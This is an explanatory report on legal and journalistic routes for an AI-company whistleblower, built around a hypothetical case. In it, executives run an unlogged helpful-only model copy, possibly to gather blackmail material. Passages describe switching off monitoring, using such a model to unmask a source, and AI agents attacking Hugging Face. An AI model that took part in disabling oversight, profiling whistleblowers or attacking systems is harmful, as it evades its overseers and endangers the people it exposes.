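The FTC's case against Uber shows how the agency might act when a company breaks a promise to monitor its own staff. In 2014, after reports that Uber employees had been tracking passengers, the company promised to monitor closely how its staff used customers' data. The FTC alleged that Uber soon stopped using the automated system it had built for this. Under a settlement announced in 2017, Uber had to accept outside audits for 20 years. During the investigation, Uber concealed a data breach from the FTC, and in 2022 a jury convicted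 its former security chief of obstructing the agency. A frontier developer would be in a similar position if it promised customers to monitor internal use but let three executives switch the logs off. But the FTC took almost three years to reach a settlement with Uber, and it usually can't fine a company for a first deception.

The engineer would also have to show that consumers were misled about something they cared about. Most people who pay for a chatbot have never read anything about internal logging. The case would be much stronger if the executives had searched customers' conversations for information about the official's debts, because many customers care who reads their conversations. She has no evidence of this, but an investigator should ask where the model got its information.

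The FTC has no award programme like the SEC's, and no general federal law protects a private employee merely for sending the FTC a tip. In California she could rely on section 1102.5 if she reasonably believed that the company had broken consumer law. Her lawyer could send the same facts to both agencies but should file with the SEC first, because the SEC can refuse her an award if she comes forward only after the SEC or certain other authorities have asked her about the matter.

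### What the president can do to both agencies

For 90 years, federal law let a president dismiss an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that limit by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter because keeping her wouldn't fit his priorities. Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026) notes that the majority left open whether some bodies, such as the Federal Reserve, might keep their protection.

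The SEC is unlikely to be among them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented, named it as one of the agencies whose structure the ruling would upset, according to the ABA Journal. The SEC was already short of commissioners. Gibson Dunn reports that Caroline Crenshaw left in January 2026 and that Hester Peirce planned to leave in November. Unless the president had filled a seat by then, only two of the five commissioners would remain to vote on whether to authorise a subpoena.

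The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps run the president's AI policy as co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that in October accused Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably keep receiving disproportionate government scrutiny, and the FTC's demands seemed to Curi to support that prediction. If the engineer works at Anthropic, the FTC may be eager to hear from her, but the company could also portray her warning as part of a political campaign, which would make it harder for others to judge her evidence on its merits.

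If a company is on better terms with the White House, the danger is that nobody follows up on a warning. In May 2026 Elon Musk's trust agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle an SEC case over his late disclosure of a large stake in Twitter. The SEC had alleged that the delay saved him at least $150 million. The small settlement doesn't prove that anyone intervened, though critics may suspect a favour because Musk had worked in the administration the year before. The SEC has also been dropping or settling other cases it inherited, some against people with no such connection.

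Presidential control could help if the president took the engineer's warning seriously. He could push a slow agency to act within days, and voters could blame him if it didn't. But this would be little help if the executives were gathering material on a senator for somebody in the White House, because the president could dismiss any commissioner who voted for a subpoena. The executives would probably know that. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, warned that the powers of the independent agencies "have just been reassigned to the President".

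Even if the engineer suspects that the misuse serves people in government, she can still file with the SEC if her lawyer has found a false statement to investors. A written tip can secure her Dodd-Frank protection whether or not any commissioner acts on it. A political appointee might read it, so she should leave out anything that identifies her or her colleague and send the fuller account to California's Attorney General, whom the president cannot dismiss.

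## What courts can order, and who can ask them

A judge can order a company to stop using a model, keep its records and admit an outside examiner, sometimes on the same day as the request. Anyone who disobeys risks a fine or jail for contempt of court. No other recipient of a warning has such a strong power, but judges act only when asked by someone with standing, a legal right to bring that particular case. The engineer who found the private copy probably lacks standing to seek an order against it.

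### Who can ask a judge to stop the misuse

An attorney general has the best claim to a court order. California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state relies on in its suit against OpenAI, lets the attorney general seek an order against any business practice that breaks another law, so he could seek one over a breach of the company's frontier AI framework. The company would object that legislators chose fines for such breaches, but they also wrote that SB 53 does not limit remedies under existing law, which weakens the objection.

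| Who asks | What they need | Likely obstacle in the engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | A breach of state law | He has to believe her first |
| SEC or FTC | A breach of the laws it enforces | She must find a false statement or an unfair practice |
| The company itself | A decision by its board | The accused executives may hear of the vote |
| A single director | A purpose connected with the job | He can demand records but usually can't sue for the company |
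| Shareholder | Shares held at the time of the misuse | A dispute over whether the board should sue instead |
| Competitor | A loss of its own | No sign that the executives harmed one |
| Advocacy group | Lost money or diverted resources | It must learn of the misuse from someone |

Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, gives every director a right to inspect the company's records. The state's Court of Chancery can enforce that right quickly. But in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), Delaware's Supreme Court held that being a director does not by itself entitle someone to sue on the company's behalf.

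Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. The engineer may own shares herself, since frontier developers pay staff partly in stock, and she could in theory sue the chief executive for misusing company property. She would have to sue under her own name. She would also have to ask the board to sue first, or persuade a judge that the directors were too compromised to decide fairly, which lawyers can argue about for months.

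A competitor needs evidence connecting its own loss to the company it sues. xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets that Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, had allegedly stolen. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced Li to take them, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

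The senator and the official named on the folders could also sue over harm to themselves. But they may not know about the folders, and someone being blackmailed has a strong reason to keep quiet.

### What the employee can sue over

An employee can usually sue only over what the company does to her. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice she challenges, and the engineer has lost neither because of the private copy. If the company fired her, the dismissal, not the copy, would be the cause of her lost wages. A judge could reinstate her without ordering the company to shut down the copy.

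The main exception is the federal False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against the government and keep a share of the money recovered. The person files the complaint under seal, which keeps it secret for at least 60 days while the Justice Department investigates. The company doesn't receive a copy until the judge allows it. This secrecy would suit the engineer well, but she would need evidence of a false claim for payment, such as evidence that the company charged a federal agency for a model while falsely certifying that it logged all internal use. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that these private suits are unconstitutional, though other courts had long upheld them.

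### How interim orders work

Interim orders apply until the court decides the case. A temporary restraining order lasts for days or weeks, while a preliminary injunction can last until the end of the trial.

Federal judges apply much the same test to both. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court required a plaintiff to show four things:

- She is likely to win the case.
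- She is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardship favours her.
- The order is in the public interest.

When deciding whether to grant an interim injunction, California judges mainly consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much harm each side would suffer if the interim decision were wrong. Strength on one point can make up for some weakness on the other. If an attorney general sues under a law that expressly allows injunctions and shows that he will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the company.

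Irreparable harm is harm that money can't put right. In June 2026 Legion, an Anthropic customer, sued the American government after losing access to the Fable 5 model. It argued that AI develops too fast for a company that falls behind to catch up, and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Whoever sued in the engineer's case would have a simpler argument, because no payment can bring back deleted records.

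A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and without warning the other side. To issue one without warning, a federal judge needs sworn evidence of specific facts showing that irreparable harm would occur before the other side could respond, and the plaintiff's lawyer must explain why giving notice would be unwise. The federal order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. In California state court, the judge must normally hold a hearing within 15 days, or 22 for good cause.

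AI companies have used such orders against their own staff. xAI sued Li himself in August 2025, and within about a week a federal judge temporarily restricted his work for OpenAI and ordered him to surrender devices for examination. The engineer needs a similar order against her executives.

A preliminary injunction takes longer because the defendant gets to answer. On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he cited the attack on Hugging Face and several other incidents, and argued that OpenAI had publicly endorsed such a restriction. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," his motion said. The motion was still pending more than six weeks later, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With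 Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman said after the filing that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, but this doesn't show that the motion caused the pause.

### SB 53's easier standard for employees

Judges rarely treat the loss of a job as irreparable harm, because they can award back pay later. Under SB 53, a covered employee can seek an interim order without having to show irreparable harm. She has to show only "reasonable cause" to believe that the company has broken the act's whistleblower rules, which is easier than showing that she will probably win. The judge must also consider the chilling effect on colleagues, who may be afraid to use their own rights if they see her punished.

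The order remains in force while the company appeals. This helps her because an appeal in California normally suspends an order that requires someone to act, and an order to take an employee back may count as one. The company could still dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her claim, and it will probably look for some. If she wins, the judge may make the company pay her legal fees.

At trial, once the employee has linked her dismissal to her warning, the burden of proof shifts to the company. If the company says it fired her for opening files outside her job, it will need strong evidence, such as earlier dismissals for the same thing.

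Most of these rules are older than SB 53. California's general whistleblower law has had a similar burden of proof for two decades, and in 2017 the state added interim orders on reasonable cause. An engineer who isn't sure she is a covered employee can therefore seek the same protection under section 1102.5, if she reported a breach of law.

### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its early employees and was in a senior position within months. He says that Elon Musk expected the company to test its models properly, but that his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored those instructions and rejected Kim's proposals for safeguards on the chatbot Grok. According to Kim, Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to speak to the company's leaders about safety.

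Kim sued on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX, xAI's parent company, planned to sell shares to the public. His lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) in Santa Clara County, accusing both companies of retaliation, wrongful termination and unfair competition. They did not list SB 53 among the claims, presumably because the act took effect more than three months after his dismissal.

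Kim, who now runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is seeking unspecified damages. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to questions. No reported ruling has yet addressed his account.

xAI would probably dispute that Kim reported a violation of law. He says he complained that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, and the company could reply that this was a prediction. The engineer would have a stronger case, because she can describe an existing copy and five weeks of missing logs. But even a complete victory for Kim would mainly compensate him and would not necessarily change how xAI tests Grok.

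### The advocacy groups' suit against five companies

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They are seeking a much broader order, which would stop all five from developing more advanced models. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads the case.

The groups rely on the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, as California does in its suit against OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful. Three involve deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The other two are developing AI that improves itself and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

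Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements help show that the companies knew of the danger, but a judge would still have to find a breach of law.

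*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups claim standing because they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from these models. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), as long as the group spent the resources on something besides the lawsuit. The United States Supreme Court took a stricter view in 2024, so the groups had a good reason to choose a state court.

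Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. By 13 November no defendant had filed an answer, and no ruling had been reported. The burden the order would impose is a serious obstacle, because a judge would have to weigh it against a danger whose size experts dispute. Bot Mutiny also mentions a separate suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow development.

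An advocacy group that knew about the engineer's discovery could ask for a far less burdensome order, such as one to restore the logs on one copy. But neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists advocacy groups among the recipients of protected disclosures. If she gave her evidence to such a group, she might lose her job and have no legal remedy.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose by turning it into a profit-making business. He asked the court to undo the restructuring, remove both men and order the return of up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Snappr's *Musk v. Altman*. Few plaintiffs have asked a court to make such extensive changes at a frontier developer.

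In November 2024 Musk requested a preliminary injunction against the restructuring. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused it the following March because he hadn't shown that he was likely to win. She offered him an early trial instead, which opened more than a year later.

OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk's donations came without conditions and that the company needed the restructuring to compete with Google DeepMind, The Decoder (2026) reported. They also said he had sued too late, which depended on when the alleged breach took place. Musk dated it to 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft led OpenAI to remove its limits on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit arm in 2019. The judge twice declined to settle the question of timing before trial, according to the Daily Journal.

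After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the deadlines. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, 18 May 2026. The American Bazaar quotes her as saying she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Neither she nor the jury decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity. Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal.

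The case nevertheless revealed more about a frontier developer's leaders than any regulator has. During the stage of a civil case called discovery, lawyers can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. This is how Ilya Sutskever's memo about Altman and Mira Murati's testimony about the skipped safety review became public. But Sutskever gave his deposition almost two years after the board dismissed Altman. Plaintiffs can ask for faster discovery when they request an interim order, and anyone suing over the private copy should do so.

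### Arbitration clauses, sealed papers and technical experts

Many employment contracts contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator. In November 2026 a federal appeals court let eight former SpaceX employees stay in open court because a federal law exempts sexual harassment disputes from compulsory arbitration. They say the company fired them for complaining about Musk's sexually charged posts, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*. The engineer has no sexual harassment claim, so an arbitration clause in her contract could keep her retaliation case private.

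An arbitration clause doesn't keep every dispute out of court. An employer can't use a clause signed before the dispute to force a Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claim into arbitration. California judges can also grant an interim order during arbitration if the arbitrator's decision might otherwise come too late to be useful. The clause doesn't bind the Attorney General, who never signed it.

California's courts presume that their records are open, and a judge who seals them must find an interest that outweighs public access. Sealing keeps papers from the public, but the company's lawyers would normally still receive the full version. To hide a request from the executives, a lawyer has to persuade the judge to act without notifying the company. If the engineer later sues over retaliation, federal law gives her some immunity for trade secrets that she files under seal.

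Few judges could tell from an access log whether a missing record was suspicious. Each side can hire an expert, but two paid experts may contradict each other. Federal and California judges can appoint a neutral expert, and in trade-secret cases they often have an examiner copy the disks before the parties argue over their contents. The same procedure would work for the private copy.

### The Attorney General takes the engineer's case to court

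Suppose the Attorney General's deputies believe the engineer. On Tuesday they ask a judge in San Francisco for a temporary restraining order without notice. The order would suspend the three accounts, let a neutral examiner copy the access list, the logging history and the usage meters, and forbid anyone to alter the copy or its records. If the executives are running a real test, a two-week interruption would do them very little harm, so this request is much easier to grant than a halt to all development.

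The deputies would still need a breach of law they could probably prove. If the company's framework promises to log all internal use, they have one. If the framework is vague, they have to rely on the two folders and the crash report, and the judge may refuse the order or insist on hearing from the company first.

How deputies deliver the order matters almost as much as what it requires. If they hand it to the chief executive's assistant, someone could delete the records before the examiner finds the right computer. The deputies should bring the examiner and go first to whoever can lock the records, perhaps the head of infrastructure or the outside cloud company that owns the machines.

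The engineer may also have to give up her anonymity, because the judge needs sworn facts and her statement is the best source. Federal judges can consider secondhand evidence at this stage, so an investigator could sometimes describe what a confidential witness saw. California's judges are stricter about such evidence. Her lawyer should ask the court to withhold her name until the examiner has finished copying, and should have a retaliation claim ready to file on the day the company learns who she is.

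## Journalists and public statements

An employee can talk to a journalist without legal standing, and the journalist can publish the story without a judge's permission. But a newspaper can't make a company restore a log or suspend an account. It depends on readers who have some influence over the company, such as its staff, investors, regulators and voters. Those readers responded very differently to two disclosures about AI companies, one in 2024 and one in 2026.

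### OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox published Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024). Piper had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, she wrote that it barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

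Altman replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. On Wednesday 22 May, Vox published leaked documents that made his claim of ignorance harder to believe. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents that put departing employees' equity at risk. Altman had signed incorporation documents from April 2023 that gave the company wide power to take equity back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter requiring a release of legal claims within 60 days. In two cases Vox reviewed, departing employees had only seven days to sign. When one of them hired a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead warned that he might be unable to sell it.

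That Wednesday, Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer took questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday, six days after the first story, OpenAI sent former employees a memo promising that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and released most former staff from it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Other terms stayed in dispute, and whistleblowers complained about them to the SEC.

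### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws concentrate on illegal acts. They asked companies to promise four things:

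- No contract would forbid criticism about risks, and no company would punish critics through their vested equity.
- Staff would have a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- Staff could raise risks in public if they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

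The letter's signatories accepted that staff should use an adequate anonymous process before going public, once one exists. By that standard, the engineer could go to the press now if her company has no such process. But the letter is only a request to companies, and the law protects public disclosure much less than reports to officials.

The letter said little about what any company had done. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that one of the letter's organisers, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, made only one specific complaint in interviews: some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements may have kept them from saying more. Even so, Bullock and Arnold credit the dispute over exit paperwork with helping to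 persuade lawmakers that AI staff needed new protection, which led to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on the main training of new models, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

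Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in posts quoted by CTech that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, but did not call it fake. Coxon accused no executive of misusing a model, and he told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared it would have to.

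He gave up his Anthropic equity to say this. He left after four months, two months before any of it would have vested, while the company was preparing to go public. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which gives him a financial interest in the industry, but a general slowdown would be unlikely to make those shares more valuable.

Neither company immediately responded to Huamani's request for comment, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. On 12 September Amodei published a letter calling for slower development. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) quoted Coxon calling the letter "a substantial step". Altman and Musk also agreed within days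 that development needed to slow.

The executives were already under other pressures when Coxon resigned. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, both companies had paused some tests over the summer, and OpenAI's chief scientist had published his own concerns two days before the resignation. Coxon probably made it harder for the executives to stay quiet. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*).

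On 5 October Coxon testified voluntarily before all 51 members of the New York City Council, who were considering 10 AI bills. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified under subpoena. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Coxon told the council AI now wrote most of the code at the AI companies and "people do not check it that carefully anymore". Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said their companies were focused on safety, and they were open to some of the council's proposals. One proposal would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena, and that the council's speaker, Julie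 Menin, planned to go to court over it.

Menin also invited employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). New York's general whistleblower law counts an elected local council as a public body, so an employee in the city could do so with some legal protection, although the council could not search a data centre on her behalf.

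### Why the exit agreements changed so quickly

In 2024, anyone could read OpenAI's disputed clause and see who had signed the papers. The company could withdraw the clause with a memo. By its own account it had never used the clause, so it gave up little by withdrawing it. Current staff had their own equity at stake and could question the executives in person that week.

Coxon was asking for something no single company could deliver, because a developer that slows down alone may fall behind. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he offered no screenshots, emails or examples that regulators could act on. She also quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg's view that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed nothing private about their practices. Krietzberg's description is fair, but Coxon was objecting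 to a race that both companies openly admit to, so there may have been no hidden document to leak. Forlini thought his example might make it easier for other researchers to speak.

Specific objections can fail too. According to Gioino, Turner told the council how he had tried to stop Google's contract with the Pentagon. He sent Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, a 25-page proposal with contract wording and ways to oversee the work, but Google signed the contract before two policy executives had finished assessing the proposal. By the time Turner published his account in July, Google would have had to reopen a signed contract to satisfy him.

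The engineer's complaint, which concerns one copy of a model, resembles the one about the exit agreements. But the engineer's evidence is on computers that the accused executives control, and the company could shut down that copy in minutes. Former OpenAI employees had their own copies of the exit agreements, so the company couldn't make them disappear when a reporter called.

### How a reporter would check the engineer's story

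An investigative reporter would first confirm that the engineer works where she says she does and could have seen what she describes. Before she gives any details, they would agree on how the article may refer to her. The reporter would then look for corroboration, most obviously from the colleague. If he only repeats what she told him, the reporter still has only one source, but if he looks at the copy himself, he may leave his name in the access records.

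People who know nothing about the copy could also help. A former employee could explain whether the company normally logs its helpful-only models. Someone close to the senator might know whether anyone from the company had mentioned his private affairs, though asking could start a rumour that reaches the executives.

The reporter would also need an expert to say whether what the employee described was normal. Vox asked four specialists in employment law whether OpenAI's exit terms were normal, and one called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". In this case, an outside researcher who had tested helpful-only models could say whether a confidential test would run for five weeks without records. The reporter could describe the setup without naming the company, and should ask the researcher for both the best innocent explanation and the worst explanation.

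Asking for comment is the hardest step. Reporters normally give the people they accuse a summary of the claims and time to answer, partly because the answer may show that the story is wrong. In this case, three executives would learn from the summary which copy to delete. A reporter can ask last and set a short deadline, but the executives could delete the copy in minutes. Sending the same questions to the company's outside directors at the same time would help, because someone other than the accused could then order staff to preserve the records.

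Lawyers then review the draft. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, American public figures who sue for defamation must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The chief executive of a frontier developer would almost certainly count as a public figure. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court also protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a public matter, because he had played no part in the recording, but that protection does not extend to the person who leaks.

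Even with these protections, careful lawyers would probably cut the accusation of blackmail, since two folders and a crash report don't prove it. They could defend a narrower story that three executives ran an unreleased model for five weeks with its safeguards and logging off. That might be enough, because directors would have to ask why, the Attorney General could compare the practice with the company's published framework, and investors would want to know whether the chief executive could stay. Employees would understand better than anyone how odd the missing logs are, though they may side with the chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023.

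### Protecting the source

Nearly every American state gives reporters some protection from having to name a source, through a "shield law" or court rulings. California's constitution prevents judges from holding a journalist in contempt for refusing. There is no federal shield law. The House of Representatives passed a bill to create one, the PRESS Act, in January 2024, but it did not pass the Senate. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying to a grand jury, although many federal courts have since recognised a limited privilege in other cases. In 2025 the Justice Department withdrew rules that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in leak investigations. The engineer has leaked no government secret, but a company could ask federal prosecutors to treat her disclosure as theft of trade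 secrets.

Shield laws restrict what courts can demand from the reporter, but they don't stop an employer from searching its own systems. In 2017 the Intercept, an investigative news site, showed American officials a copy of a secret National Security Agency report to check that it was genuine. An internal audit found that six people had printed the report and that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the Intercept from her work computer. She went to prison. The engineer's employer would have only two likely suspects, including the engineer.

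The company's own AI tools make such a search faster. A model with access to staff messages, door records and computer logs could list everyone who looked at those machines, then compare their writing with quotations in the article. Safeguards might make an ordinary model refuse to unmask a whistleblower, but the executives' copy is helpful-only and keeps no record of their requests. The engineer should therefore contact the reporter only from her own devices, away from the office, and the reporter should paraphrase her. The newsroom also has to keep her material out of any transcription or summarising tool that runs on the company's models, since it might pass through the company's servers.

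### What the article should leave out

Publishing some details would help other people misuse a model. Readers need to know that a copy of the model had no safeguards or logs, who could use it and for how long. They don't need to know how to switch off the logging, which requests worked best or where the copy is stored. An unguarded helpful-only model would be a valuable target for thieves, so its location should not be made public at least until somebody has secured or deleted the copy.

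But if the reporter leaves out too much, readers may dismiss the story as vague, as some did with Coxon's posts. The reporter could let two or three independent experts see the technical evidence and say in the article, under their own names, what they think it shows. The reporter also needs to be careful about the official named on the folder, because printing what the crash report says about his debts would spread the information that the executives may have wanted to use against him.

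## What evidence an employee may lawfully take and show

Officials, judges and reporters will ask the engineer what she can show them. The private copy, its settings, the usage meters and the crash report belong to her employer and are on its computers. If she copies too much, the company can sue her and draw attention away from the executives. She should consult her own lawyer before she takes anything, because this section describes the law and is not legal advice.

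### Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. A frontier developer's model weights and training methods are examples. The law protects them even if an employee never signed anything. Most employees have also signed a confidentiality agreement, which may cover internal messages, audit findings and almost anything else the company treats as private.

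The fact that three executives ran a model without logs may not be a trade secret, because keeping it quiet gives the company no obvious advantage over competitors. But the engineer's contract almost certainly makes it confidential. This matters because Congress has given whistleblowers immunity from trade-secret claims but not from contract claims.

Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets a maximum of 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government, and it counts unauthorised downloading and photographing as theft. When no foreign government is involved, prosecutors must show that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. An employee who only wants to report misuse is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted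 for it.

A lawsuit for breach of contract is more likely. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce confidentiality agreements against whistleblowers, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that an agreement can still deter employees who can't predict how a court will rule. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help because, as Bullock and Arnold note, no contract could waive the rights it creates.

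### The federal immunity and its conditions

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added an immunity for whistleblowers, now 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b). It protects employees, contractors and consultants from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law.

The employee must make the disclosure in confidence. A private meeting with an investigator qualifies, but testimony at a public hearing does not.

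The employee must make the disclosure to a lawyer or to a "Federal, State, or local government official", whom she can reach directly or through someone else, such as her lawyer. The quoted phrase seems to cover only American officials, so the European AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute probably don't qualify. A trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust isn't a government official. An employee who writes to any of these three should describe the misuse and leave out technical secrets.

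Her purpose must be "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, though she doesn't have to be right about the violation. If she also keeps a file to use in her next job or to bargain over severance pay, she could lose the immunity.

She can also put a trade secret in a court filing if she files it under seal. If she sues over retaliation, she may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case on the same condition, but she may not otherwise disclose it without a court order.

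The federal immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, advocacy groups or the general public, or reports of dangers that break no law. In California, SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns the Attorney General about a lawful but catastrophic risk, but the federal immunity might not cover the technical details in her warning. The engineer can avoid this gap because she suspects blackmail and a breach of the company's framework.

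The immunity also doesn't excuse "unlawful access of material by unauthorized means", and its text doesn't address breaking a contract or keeping company property. Employers must mention the immunity in any agreement on confidential information, or refer there to a policy that explains how to report violations. A company that does neither can't collect punitive damages or legal fees from that employee in a federal trade-secret suit, so the engineer's lawyer should check her contract for the notice.

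### When the company disputes the employee's purpose

Timothy Loftus, a director of disability benefits at the insurer Unum, tried to rely on the immunity a few months after it became law. Unum's lawyers had interviewed him for an internal investigation into how it handled claims. That Sunday, cameras filmed him leaving the office with two boxes and a briefcase, and two days later he left with a shopping bag full of documents. He gave them to his lawyer and refused to return them.

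Unum sued, and in *Unum Group v. Loftus* (D. Mass. 2016) Judge Timothy Hillman declined to dismiss the case. He couldn't yet tell which documents Loftus had taken, whether all of them had gone to the lawyer, or whether Loftus had other plans for them. He ordered Loftus to deliver the documents to the court by the next day, destroy all copies and give nothing to anyone else without permission. He based the order on conversion, the legal wrong of keeping someone else's property, which the immunity doesn't cover.

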